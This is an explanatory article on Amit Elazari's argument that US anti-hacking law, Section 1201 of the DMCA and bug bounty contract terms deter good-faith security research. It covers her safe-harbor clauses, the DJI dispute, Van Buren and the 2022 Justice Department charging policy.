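# Amit Elazari on US anti-hacking and anti-circumvention law as barriers to good-faith research

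## Who is Amit Elazari, and which laws are at issue?

Amit Elazari is a legal scholar and technology-policy practitioner who argues that American law deters people from testing computer systems in good faith. She summarized this claim in a 2017 guest article for the security company Tripwire: "Hackers want to play by the rules, but the rules won't let them." In *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy* (2018), she blames "murky and overbroad" anti-hacking laws and the take-it-or-leave-it contracts companies use to shift the legal risk of testing onto the tester.

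The hackers she means are security researchers, who look for flaws in software so that someone can fix them before criminals exploit them. Some work at universities, some work for companies, and others work for themselves. Those who work for themselves earn part of their living from bug bounty programs, in which an organisation offers to pay outsiders who report security flaws under its rules.

Elazari came to the subject through contracts. She practised law in Israel and then took a doctorate at Berkeley Law. Her dissertation, *Unconscionability 2.0 and the IP Boilerplate* (2018), dealt with standard-form contracts that rewrite intellectual-property law. Copyright law often lets people study a program in ways that its licence forbids. Hardly anyone reads these licences and nobody negotiates them, so companies end up making rules that she thinks courts and legislators should make. Her examples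 include researchers who want to reverse engineer voting machines and farmers who want to repair the software in their own tractors. She proposed that courts apply unconscionability, the doctrine that lets them refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term, by asking whether a term serves or defeats the aims of intellectual-property law.

In August 2018, while she was finishing her doctorate, Elazari launched disclose.io with Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programs for others (Bugcrowd, 2018). The project offers ready-made contract language to protect researchers. It merged three earlier efforts, including a template by Elazari, according to the project's history, *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* (2026). By the time of her conference talk *Hacking the Law* (2021), she was a director of global cybersecurity policy at Intel. She later co-founded OpenPolicy, a company that sells policy information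 and advocacy, and is its chief executive, according to her SXSW speaker page, *Amit Elazari*. She spoke for OpenPolicy at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), in support of an exemption for AI research.

### One device, three kinds of liability

Suppose a researcher buys a home-security hub, which monitors doors and windows and lets its owner check on them by phone. The researcher opens the hub, decrypts its software and finds signs that the maker's server accepts commands it should reject, then sends the server some commands to check. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) builds its examples around a similar product.

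The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, concerns permission to access a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act concerns digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Contract law concerns the terms the researcher agreed to when setting up the hub.

| Step | CFAA | Section 1201 | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the hub and examining what is not locked | Generally no liability, since the researcher owns the hub | No circumvention | Possible breach, if the terms bar reverse engineering |
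| Decrypting the software or disabling a security check | Generally no liability | Likely circumvention, lawful only under an exemption | Possible breach |
| Sending test commands to the maker's server | Depends on the maker's permission | Matters only if the test bypasses a lock on copyrighted material | Possible breach of the online service's terms |
| Publishing a tool that does the decryption | Generally no liability | Possible breach of a separate ban on trafficking in such tools | Possible breach |

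### The CFAA and the maker's server

Congress passed the CFAA in 1986, when only about 2,000 computers were on the internet, according to *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), a summary by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigns to change the law. The provision that troubles researchers most applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. It covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, according to the statute's text on govinfo, the federal government's publications site, and that includes practically everything online.

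Authorization here means permission to access the computer, and the two phrases describe different ways of lacking it. Access without authorization is the outsider's offence. A researcher who gets into the server's administration panel with no account for it could expect to be charged with this. An insider, who has permission to use the computer, exceeds authorized access by using it to obtain or alter information they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". A researcher who logs in with an ordinary customer account and pulls up a neighbour's alarm records would face this charge. Congress's definition of the insider's offence is not very helpful, and it left "without authorization" undefined. The Supreme Court narrowed the insider's offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

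Taking the hub apart at home raises little CFAA risk, because research on one's own devices generally involves no unauthorized access. The server belongs to someone else, so Park and Albert advise getting written permission and checking that the person who gives it really owns the machine. They also point to cases in which courts found liability even though a misconfigured server answered commands from anyone, so a lack of access controls is not a reliable defence. A test that knocks the server offline also brings in the provision on unauthorized access that causes damage and loss. One part of that provision requires no intent to do harm, and "damage" includes any impairment to the availability of a system.

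The same conduct can lead to prosecution by the government, a private lawsuit or both. A first conviction for obtaining information carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, acted to further another crime or tort, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. Read literally, "private financial gain" might cover someone testing in the hope of a reward. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone lost money to prove the basic offence. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research, but that instruction doesn't bind the courts or prevent companies from suing.

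Any private party who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue, whether or not they own the computer, but they must also prove that the conduct involved one of five listed harms. Four of these are interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain government computers. The fifth, which a company suing a researcher would normally rely on, is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

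This threshold is easier to meet than it looks, because the CFAA defines "loss" as any reasonable cost to any victim, including the cost of responding to the offence and assessing the damage. If the hub's maker reads the researcher's report and hires consultants to examine its logs, their fees alone might exceed $5,000, even if nothing was damaged. Some courts have counted such costs, but others, since *Van Buren*, have limited "loss" to technical harm. Park and Albert describe this area of law as in flux.

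### Section 1201 and the hub's software

A researcher who buys the hub owns the hardware, but the maker usually keeps the copyright in the software. Section 1201 protects the technological protection measures, such as encryption or a password, that control access to that software. Circumventing such a measure means descrambling or decrypting the work, or otherwise acting to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. Owning the hub does not give the researcher that authority.

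A researcher who uses software without infringing copyright may still be liable under Section 1201 for circumventing its access controls. Most courts treat fair use, the doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying for purposes such as research, as a defence to infringement but not to circumvention. One federal appeals court, however, has required some link between the circumvention and infringement.

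Section 1201 also covers weak locks. Courts have applied it to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and to software that excludes cheats from online games. But several courts have held that logging in with someone else's valid password is not circumvention, although at least one court in California disagreed. Working out how to defeat a lock without defeating it is not circumvention either, but reprogramming a device to skip its security checks may be. Criminal liability also requires a wilful act for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and prosecutors have mostly gone after people who sell circumvention technology. An independent researcher is more likely to face a civil suit than prosecution.

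Section 1201 has a permanent exception for security testing, but the tester needs authorization from the owner or operator of the computer being tested. The researcher, as the hub's owner, can arguably authorize testing of the hub, but only the maker or its hosting company can authorize testing of the server. A companion exception for encryption research requires only a good-faith effort to obtain authorization, though some lawyers read it as covering only encryption that protects media from copying. Park and Albert report that no defendant has ever successfully invoked one of these permanent exceptions in court, so researchers have little guidance on either.

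Most researchers therefore look to temporary exemptions, which are granted through a proceeding called the triennial rulemaking. Every three years, people who want to circumvent protection measures for a lawful purpose propose an exemption for a particular class of works. The Copyright Office collects written comments for and against, holds hearings and makes a recommendation, and the Librarian of Congress decides. At the 2024 hearing where Elazari appeared, lawyers from the Copyright Office questioned both sides. Opponents included representatives of the film, music and video-game industries and of the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. An exemption lasts three years, and its wording can change at each renewal. The security research exemption became considerably broader between 2015 and 2018, and slightly broader in 2021. In August 2024, Park and Albert expected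 the round then under way to renew it.

The 2021 exemption covers circumvention on a "lawfully acquired device", or on another computer with the authorization of its owner or operator, "solely for the purpose of good-faith security research". To qualify as good-faith security research, the work has to meet these conditions:

- The researcher carries it out in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
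- The researcher uses the findings primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices, or of the people who use them.
- The researcher does not use or keep the findings in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

Warning the maker before publication counts in the researcher's favour, but the exemption does not require it. The Justice Department adopted the same definition for its 2022 policy. As of August 2024 no court had interpreted "solely" or "lawfully acquired", so their exact scope was uncertain. The definition also concerns security and safety, so it fits poorly with testing an AI system for bias. The exemption Elazari supported in 2024 was meant to cover that testing.

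Someone who buys the hub in a shop, decrypts its software on a workbench and reports what they find appears well protected against a circumvention claim. That protection doesn't extend to a CFAA claim over the server or to the separate ban on trafficking in circumvention tools, which could matter if the researcher publishes the decryption program. Trafficking claims against toolmakers are uncommon, but Apple brought them against Corellium, whose tools emulate the iPhone's operating system. The parties settled before any court resolved those claims.

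### Terms of service, and how they reach back into the CFAA

An exemption from Section 1201 does not change the researcher's contracts. David Taylor, counsel for the DVD licensing body, made that point against the AI proposal at the U.S. Copyright Office hearing, arguing that the rulemaking cannot change terms of use because Section 1201 does not govern them.

Terms of service, which here include the end-user licences that come with software, often prohibit reverse engineering or security testing. Whether they bind a researcher depends on state law and on whether the researcher had notice of them. Courts generally won't enforce terms hidden on a website, but someone who created an account to use the hub will find it hard to deny having agreed to them. Clauses against reverse engineering are generally enforceable, and courts are likely to read them as covering almost any analysis meant to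 show how a product works.

Breach of contract is not a crime, and damages tend to be small, so most companies close the account or block the user instead of suing. Park and Albert add that a few may sue at a loss to deter other researchers or stop an embarrassing story from being published. A researcher who breaches the contract can also lose the licence to use the software. Continuing to use it might then lead to a copyright claim, although fair use would be a strong defence.

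Terms of service matter more when a company treats them as defining authorization, because CFAA liability depends on authorization. If the researcher tests the server from an ordinary customer account and the terms forbid testing, the hub's maker can argue that the breach made the access unauthorized, which would turn a minor contract dispute into a federal anti-hacking claim. That argument is weaker after *Van Buren* but still available. The EFF regards it as an open question whether breaking terms of service can ever violate the CFAA. Park and Albert think a contract term is unlikely to be enough by itself, but they cite a case in which the court found no authorization where the company had also sent a cease-and-desist letter. In another case, the claim failed because the company had done nothing to warn the defendant or block its access. Testing therefore becomes much riskier once the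 hub's maker has written to demand that it stop.

A maker that runs a bug bounty program can also use the same contract to authorize testing within set limits and promise not to sue anyone who keeps to them, a promise known as a safe harbor. Without that promise, the company can still sue researchers even though it runs a bug bounty program.

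## How, according to Elazari, do these laws and contract terms deter research?

In 2017 and 2018, Elazari argued that bug bounty programs can expose researchers to legal risk even while inviting them to test. She found that the legal terms of many programs withheld the permission that would make the testing lawful. Companies could remove this risk by rewriting a few sentences.

### Terms that invite testing and forbid it

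A typical bug bounty policy lists the websites or products researchers may test, the kinds of flaw that earn a reward and the techniques that are off limits. Many policies also require researchers to comply with all applicable laws. In her slides for a 2018 USENIX talk, *The Law and Economics of Bug Bounties*, Elazari gives Twitter, Yahoo, AVG, Google and Netgear as examples. If the company never says that it authorizes the testing, researchers can't tell whether they are complying with the CFAA.

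The company's general licence may then forbid the same testing. Elazari's example is the licence for AVG's antivirus software, which barred users from reverse engineering or decompiling the product, including the routines that detect malware. It also barred attempts to "gain unauthorized access" to the product or to connected networks, whether by hacking, spoofing or defeating firewalls and other protections.

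A researcher looking for flaws in antivirus software would want to do much of this. They might decompile the routine that scans incoming files to see whether a malformed file could crash it. That would breach the licence even if AVG paid for the resulting report. If AVG authorized the researcher's access, the ban on unauthorized access would no longer apply, but the ban on reverse engineering still would unless the bounty terms overrode the licence.

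Elazari also quotes terms under which submitting a bug "constitutes acceptance of our End User License Agreement". A researcher who had never accepted the licence would accept it by reporting a flaw, and the licence would usually prohibit the hacking that uncovered the flaw. Other programs spread their legal terms across several linked documents. In the Tripwire article, she objected that companies expected hackers to become legal experts and reconcile "tens of pages of conflicting terms".

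Elazari said in Help Net Security's *Bugcrowd launches Disclose.io to provide a safe harbor for white hat hackers* that companies usually don't mean to leave out language that protects researchers. But companies and bounty platforms write the terms, and their interests differ from those of the researchers who bear the risk. In 2017 she urged researchers to bargain collectively for better terms.

### DJI and Kevin Finisterre

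Elazari's main example is a dispute between drone maker DJI and security researcher Kevin Finisterre. DJI announced a bug bounty program in August 2017. Finisterre then gained access to flight logs and customers' images, including photos of passports and driving licences, according to Techdirt's *Drone-Maker DJI Offers Bug Bounty Program, Then Threatens Bug-Finder With The CFAA* (2017). Some of the logs came from accounts associated with government and military domains.

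DJI offered Finisterre $30,000, but the two sides then disagreed about whether the flaw was within the program's scope, Elazari said in a UCLA talk sometime before 2020. While Finisterre was negotiating a non-disclosure agreement, DJI's legal department sent him a notice that he might face charges under the CFAA, SecurityWeek reported. In a passage quoted by DroneDJ, Finisterre wrote that at least four lawyers had told him the agreement was extremely risky. He expected to pay a lawyer several thousand dollars to make it safe to sign. DJI's final offer gave him no protection against legal action, according to Techdirt. He turned down the money and published his findings in November 2017.

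DJI (2017) responded the same day, calling Finisterre a "hacker" who had refused its standard terms and threatened the company. In a statement carried by The Next Web (2017), it said it "did warn" him with a draft letter about unauthorized use of the data. On 25 November DJI denied threatening him or demanding his silence. It described the letter as an unsigned draft about activities outside the program that might have broken the law. DJI said he had kept negotiating for two weeks after receiving it, and that the last terms it offered would have let him publish after 90 days. It also said it had paid almost a dozen other researchers and that his case was an outlier.

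Both sides therefore agree that DJI sent a legal warning, whatever they call it. DJI's explanation that some of Finisterre's activities fell outside the program supports Elazari's point about scope: if a program doesn't define what it authorizes, a researcher may learn its limits only after reporting a flaw. The case is weaker evidence of deterrence, because although Finisterre lost the bounty over the dispute, he both reported the flaw and published his account.

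DJI later rewrote its terms. In the new version, which Elazari reproduces in the USENIX slides, DJI grants participants limited "authorized access" under the CFAA, waives claims under the DMCA and promises support if anyone else takes legal action against them.

### How common are missing protections?

*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) calls cases like Finisterre's "inherently anecdotal". Elazari's broader evidence comes from reading bug bounty contracts. In 2017 she described a survey of "tens" of bug bounty terms. By 2018 she had read hundreds, and at UCLA she put the number at 300 to 400. She found that programs usually made the technical scope clear but often said little or nothing about legal authorization, and she concluded that a safe harbor was "the exception not the standard". She doesn't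 explain in the slides or the talk how she chose the contracts or how many lacked each protection, so her evidence shows a pattern but not its exact frequency.

Elazari cites a study by Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018), *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*. They collected the rules of 111 public programs on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, in January 2016, and had a detailed history for 77 of them. Of those 77, 17 had a clause about legal action. Elazari describes all 17 as promising not to sue, but the study counted any clause stating when the organisation "may (or may not)" bring a lawsuit. At most 17 programs therefore made the promise, which slightly strengthens her point. The sample leaves out invitation-only programs, which Elazari says make up most of the market.

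The study gives less support to the idea that legal protection brings in more bug reports. Programs with a legal clause resolved an average of 134 bugs a year, against 50 for programs without one, but the two groups also differed in other ways, such as age and the length of their rules. When Laszka and colleagues controlled for such differences in an analysis of 54 programs, they found no statistically significant association between having a legal clause and the number of bugs resolved.

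### What do researchers say they fear?

The figure Elazari repeats most often is that 60% of researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. It comes from *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a survey report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). This federal agency had convened companies, researchers and civil-society groups to discuss how people report flaws, and a volunteer working group ran the survey. Elazari dates the survey to September 2015, but that is when the NTIA discussions began. Rapid7's *Vulnerability Disclosure and Handling Surveys* (2016) was publicising the online forms in April 2016.

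The group received 414 responses from researchers, 210 of them in the United States and the rest in 50 other countries. It recruited through the press, social media, personal networks and industry associations, and warned that the results would lean towards people who already knew about vulnerability disclosure. The 60% figure comes from a question about which reasons for hesitation occurred to respondents when they considered reporting a flaw they had already discovered. They could select any number of reasons, including concern about being threatened with legal action.

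Researchers who ticked that box had not necessarily abandoned a project. In the same survey, 92% of researchers said they generally reported flaws through some form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder works with the vendor or an intermediary before going public. Only 4% said they typically didn't reveal them at all. Those who had gone public instead mostly cited unmet expectations, especially poor communication from the vendor. The working group concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se", though it might lead some researchers to depart from their usual practice.

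The survey is good evidence that legal worries were common among the people who answered, but it can't show how likely they were to be sued. It also can't show how much research never began, because the question was about flaws people had already found. It doesn't isolate the effect of American law either, since nearly half the respondents were outside the United States and the question didn't mention a specific statute.

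Interviews by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, come closer to measuring deterrence. CDT interviewed 20 researchers, half of them academics, for *Taking the Pulse of Hacking* (2018), according to its announcement as quoted in Schneier's *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research* (2018). The first few interviewees suggested others (Help Net Security, *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*), so the sample may reflect a few professional networks.

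According to the passages Elazari quotes, half the interviewees named the CFAA as a primary source of risk, and more than half of those (at least six people) said they avoided some or all types of research that might implicate it. Nearly half named the DMCA, and some avoided devices with access controls altogether. Unlike the NTIA survey, the interviews include accounts of changed behaviour, but 20 people recruited in this way can't establish how common such avoidance is among researchers generally.

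A larger interview study has since found similar behaviour. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain who had personally dealt with legal risk, and eight professionals who support such researchers. The interviews covered 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a summary on the blog of disclose.io, which has an interest in the findings. Some researchers had abandoned projects or kept flaws to themselves, and three described offers of "life-changing money" for the flaws they held and for their silence.

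In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report that participants mentioned contract law far more often than any other legal risk, followed by the CFAA and then the DMCA. That fits Elazari's decision to start with contract terms. But because the study recruited people who had already faced legal risk, it can't show what share of all researchers gives up work. Some participants carried on despite the risk, and in *Under Pressure* (2026), a survey of security researchers and journalists, most respondents did not retract or change their work despite receiving threats.

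### The clauses Elazari proposes

In the post announcing disclose.io, Elazari proposed that companies fix their own contracts with standard clauses anyone could copy, so that researchers wouldn't have to wait for Congress. She built on the Justice Department's *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems* (2017), which advises organisations on inviting outsiders to report flaws, with or without payment.

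Under the framework, a company would describe testing within its policy as "authorized" under the CFAA. This weakens CFAA claims by both prosecutors and private plaintiffs. A bare promise not to sue does less, because it binds only the company that makes it. In the home-security example, the maker could remove most of the CFAA risk of sending test commands to its server by listing the server in the policy and authorizing testing there. The authorization covers only the listed scope, so the company would separately promise not to sue or complain to the police over good-faith mistakes by researchers who stray outside it.

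The framework deals with remote testing of online systems, and its model clauses don't mention the DMCA. Elazari added the DMCA and state anti-hacking laws such as California's. DJI's version waives the company's right to sue under the DMCA over circumvention of its own access controls. Elazari prefers wording that goes further and authorizes the conduct. Bypassing access controls with the copyright owner's permission isn't circumvention, so there should be no claim to waive. Neither wording covers code in the product that belongs to another company.

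The next clause gives the bounty terms precedence over the user agreement where the two conflict. It would resolve the AVG problem, but only if the bounty terms permit reverse engineering. If they don't mention it, AVG could argue that there is no conflict and that the licence's ban still applies. GitHub handles the problem with a "limited exemption" from certain restrictions in its site policies.

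In the last clause, the company promises that if someone else takes legal action against the researcher, it will make known, publicly or to the court, that the researcher followed its policy. This gives the researcher useful evidence of good faith and of whatever permission the company gave, but it doesn't stop the case or pay for a lawyer.

The company can't promise more than that, because it can't waive another owner's rights. The Justice Department's example is a company that stores data on a cloud provider's servers, possibly beside other customers' data. Unless the provider has agreed, the company may be unable to authorize anyone to test those servers. The exposed data in the DJI case was likewise on Amazon's cloud service. DJI's later clause authorizes access to "its systems", which leaves open what Amazon would have to permit. The CFAA doesn't state whose authorization is required,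 as *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) points out.

Elazari recommends that companies find out whose systems a test might touch and get those owners' permission before launching a bounty program. In *#legalbugbounty*, the project that preceded disclose.io, she proposed making such permissions part of the standard terms. Her template also has the company promise not to pass a researcher's report to a third party until that party commits not to take legal action. GitHub makes a similar promise. These steps take work, and at UCLA she acknowledged that many organisations still hesitated to run bounty programs, for legal and other reasons.

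She compared the standard clauses to Creative Commons licences, the ready-made copyright permissions that many authors attach to their work. With standard clauses, a researcher could learn one set of terms instead of hundreds, companies would spend less on drafting, and a company that refused the terms would stand out.

About 19 companies had adopted suitable language when disclose.io launched. According to Elazari's 2018 slides, Bugcrowd had more than 700 programs and HackerOne had more than 800, so the adopters were roughly 1% of the total if the two platforms' programs didn't overlap. Tesla had also changed its terms after she suggested it, and offered free repairs to approved researchers who damaged their own cars while testing. No current adoption total is available. Bugcrowd's *Disclose.io and Safe Harbor* describes the platform's labels for programs that offer full or partial safe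 harbor, but gives no count of either.

### Prosecutions are rare, but companies can sue too

The main objection to Elazari's argument is that the government hardly ever prosecutes researchers. According to SC Media's *The (still) unanswered questions around the CFAA and 'good faith' security research*, Leonard Bailey, who headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said in 2022 that the department had reviewed about a decade of its cases in response to researchers' complaints. It found only one in which prosecutors had used the CFAA against a researcher for doing security research. If that is right, researchers who avoid lawful work because they expect federal prosecution are greatly overestimating the danger.

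The figure comes from the department's review of its own conduct and depends on whom the department counted as a researcher. It also leaves out investigations that never led to charges. Even so, it is the only count of prosecutions on either side of this argument, and nothing in Elazari's evidence contradicts it. The surveys and interviews measure fear and avoidance, which can be widespread even when prosecutions are very rare.

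After further discussions with researchers, Bailey himself concluded that they had a legitimate grievance about the CFAA, but that it concerned private lawsuits, which the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy can't prevent. *Shooting the Messenger*, an article on CFAA reform, argues that the cost of fixing a reported flaw counts towards the $5,000 loss threshold for a lawsuit even in courts that read "loss" narrowly, so a vendor can still sue the researcher who reported it.

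A company may be able to deter research without suing. Participants in the Park and Thomas study described legal threats as costly and disruptive even when the claim was doubtful and the company never followed through. One lawyer told Park and Thomas that appearing on a client's behalf was often enough to make a vendor back down, which suggests that some threats work mainly against people without lawyers. Counts of prosecutions and lawsuits would miss these disputes. Nobody has shown how many there are, however, so the claim that private threats are the larger risk rests on what researchers and their lawyers report.

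If private threats are the larger risk, Elazari's clauses apply to the right companies, since the company most likely to threaten a researcher is usually the one whose product has the flaw. But the clauses only help if that company adopts them. The NTIA working group cited a HackerOne finding that 94% of the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, had no established channel for outside reports.

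## What did Van Buren and the 2022 Justice Department policy change?

Between 2020 and 2022, two court rulings and a new Justice Department policy made it much harder to treat breaking a website's rules as a federal crime. These changes removed much of the criminal risk Elazari had described in 2017 and 2018. They helped less with research that gets past a technical barrier, and companies could still sue.

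### Sandvig v. Barr and research with fake accounts

Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to know whether hiring websites' algorithms discriminate by race or gender. They planned to create fictitious job seekers, post fictitious jobs and compare how the sites ranked the candidates. Each posting would state that it was fake. Sites such as LinkedIn and Glassdoor forbid false accounts, so the plan would break their terms of service. In 2016 they joined other researchers and a journalism group in a lawsuit arguing that the CFAA violated the First Amendment if it made such work a crime.

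In *Sandvig v. Barr*, the government argued that the two researchers had nothing to fear, because its charging policy and its statements to Congress cautioned against prosecuting work like theirs. The judge, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, rejected that argument. The head of the Justice Department's computer-crime section had testified that a prosecution on similar facts was not "impossible", and the judge held that non-binding guidance doesn't remove a credible threat unless the department expressly disavows prosecution. So a researcher's worry can be legally reasonable even if prosecutions are rare. The case is weaker evidence of a chilling effect, since both men had done similar work before, though Mislove testified that he worried about the risk to his students.

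In 2020 the judge ruled that breaching a consumer website's terms is not by itself a crime under the CFAA. Terms are long, change often, and are rarely read, so they give poor warning of criminal liability. Enforcing them through criminal law would also turn "each webmaster into his own legislature". To commit the offence, a user would have to get past a real barrier, such as a login. Since the planned research was legal under the CFAA, the judge dismissed the constitutional claim as moot. Other courts don't have to follow a trial court's ruling, and the judge noted that breaking the terms might still bring civil liability under other laws.

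### Van Buren and the "gates" test

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a local man named Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and took it to the sheriff's office, and the FBI set up a sting in which Albo offered Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a license plate in a police database, supposedly to check whether a woman he had met was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login, though he knew his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access, and the trial judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

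The Supreme Court reversed that result in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021, by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion depended on the word "so" in the CFAA's definition, which covers information that the user is "not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to include any limit on the circumstances of access, wherever it was written. On that reading, an employee could lawfully open a folder to prepare for a meeting, but could commit a crime by opening it to draft a job application to a competitor.

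Barrett read "so" as referring to the only method the definition had mentioned, using a computer that one is authorized to access. An employee whose login covers Folder Y can therefore open it for any reason without violating the CFAA. Taking a file from Folder X, which the login doesn't cover, is a violation even if the employee could have picked up a paper copy. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that whether someone is "entitled" to information depends on the circumstances.

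Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. A user either can or cannot enter the computer, and either can or cannot enter a particular area within it. The user's motive doesn't matter. She found support in the statute's history, because Congress had removed an earlier reference to the purpose of a user's access.

She also wrote that the government's reading would make criminals of "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens" who break computer-use policies, including people who read the news at work or use a pseudonym on Facebook. Liability would also depend on how a policy was worded. A police officer who searched a database for private purposes would commit a crime if the department banned *accessing* it for those purposes, but not if it banned only *using its information* for them.

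In footnote 8 of Van Buren, the Court declined to decide whether only technical limits can make access unauthorized or whether contracts and policies can too. Suppose the home-security company's terms forbid customers to open the server's administration panel, but the panel has no password. The company could still argue that its contract made opening the panel unauthorized. EFF thinks clever drafting won't easily turn a contract term into a criminal prohibition, because the Court refused to let liability depend on whether a rule restricts access or use.

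The test suits Wilson and Mislove better than it suits the researcher testing the hub's server, because they would use accounts that anyone could open. The hub researcher wants to know whether the server gives out records it should withhold, and the obvious way to find out is to request one. If the server returns a neighbour's alarm records, the researcher has found the flaw by entering an area that was supposed to be closed.

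Voatz, which makes a voting app, filed a brief in *Van Buren* asking the Supreme Court to read the CFAA broadly. Cable, Langevin and colleagues (2020), in *Response to Voatz's Supreme Court Amicus Brief*, warned that under a broad reading, a researcher who broke any term of a company's disclosure policy would violate the CFAA, even if the policy authorized the testing. They cite Elazari's *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy* for that point, though she did not sign the letter. *Van Buren* removed most of this danger for terms about a researcher's purpose, but it did not settle whether breaking a term that puts a whole system off limits violates the CFAA.

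### What the 2022 policy tells prosecutors

On 19 May 2022 the Department of Justice for the first time directed its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The rule is in section *9-48.000* of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for its lawyers. Prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended to do good-faith security research and did so.

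The policy takes its definition of good-faith research from the 2021 Section 1201 rulemaking and adds that looking for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify. The definition doesn't require the owner's permission, so it can help a researcher who works outside any bug bounty program. Because the testing must be designed to avoid harm, retrieving one record to confirm a flaw in the hub's server would be much easier to defend than downloading thousands.

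The definition covers only security flaws, so Wilson and Mislove would have to rely on the policy's separate treatment of terms of service. Before *Van Buren*, the department advised only that prosecution over a breach of terms "may not be warranted". The 2022 policy bars prosecutors from charging someone with exceeding authorized access solely for breaking the terms of a service open to the public. Its examples of conduct they should not charge include creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, which is almost exactly what the two researchers had proposed.

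A contract can still support a charge if it bars someone from a particular file, folder, database or account in all circumstances. A charge is also possible if the owner later withdraws permission, for instance through an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter that the recipient understands. Even then, prosecutors are instructed to decline to charge good-faith research.

The policy probably did not change many charging decisions. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the department had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith security research, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Clarifies It Won't Charge Good-Faith Cybersecurity Research With Violating CFAA* (2022), and the department's review of about a decade of cases found only one such prosecution. But researchers gained a written rule that their lawyers can cite to a prosecutor. They also gained a check on local offices. If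 the department's computer-crime specialists advise against charging someone with exceeding authorized access, a local office needs approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office to bring the charge.

But a defendant can't enforce the policy in court. The Justice Manual states that the policy creates no legal rights, and judges remain free to read the CFAA more broadly than the department does. State prosecutors don't answer to the department, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy doesn't affect civil suits. The department can also withdraw the policy without asking Congress. Most federal crimes have a five-year limitation period, so a later administration could in principle charge someone for research done while the policy was in force. The policy was still in the Justice Manual in May 2026 and had not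 been updated since May 2022.

### How a company can close a gate, or open one

Courts have since begun to address the question in footnote 8, mostly in private lawsuits, and employees have done well. In August 2025 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held in *NRA Group v. Durenleau* that employees with legitimate access to a system don't violate the CFAA by breaking workplace computer rules unless there is evidence of "code-based hacking" (Sidley, *Van Buren in Action*, 2025). The judges wrote that they meant to turn plaintiffs in such cases towards "other causes of action" (quoted in Business Law Today, *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*).

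The Third Circuit made minor changes to the opinion in October 2025 and refused to rehear the case, according to Proskauer. In December the employer asked the Supreme Court to suspend the ruling, arguing in its *Application to Recall and Stay Mandate* (2025) that the Third Circuit had read the CFAA more narrowly than its plain language allows. The holding covers current employees, so an outside researcher could use it only by analogy. It also wouldn't help much if the researcher's test involved bypassing a security check, which a court might well call code-based hacking.

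For outsiders, whether the CFAA applies depends largely on whether the owner has told them to stop. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that the CFAA probably doesn't bar people from collecting data from a public website against the owner's wishes. But EFF explains that the owner of a site that isn't fully public can still invoke the law after giving a user personal notice.

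A federal trial court in Delaware took a similar view in *Ryanair v. Booking.com*. Ryanair had sent letters telling Booking.com to stop collecting data from Ryanair's website. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' legal rights, the court found that after such a letter, the CFAA prohibits taking information that anyone could get with a free account.

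The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Do We Even Need the Computer Fraud & Abuse Act (CFAA)?* had predicted that courts would keep giving these letters such force after *Van Buren*. It calls this backwards because one side's demand then has more legal effect than a contract both sides accepted. A company embarrassed by a bug report can therefore use a letter to make it risky for the researcher to log in again, even just to check whether the flaw has been fixed.

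In March 2025, the Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Sullivan* that Uber could not make hackers' earlier access to its servers lawful by authorizing it afterward. The hackers had used stolen credentials to enter the private servers, and Uber then treated the break-in as a bug bounty report and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. The court upheld the conviction of Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, for concealing a felony. Judge Mary McKeown wrote that the hackers' use of stolen credentials was "a typical CFAA violation", according to Courthouse News.

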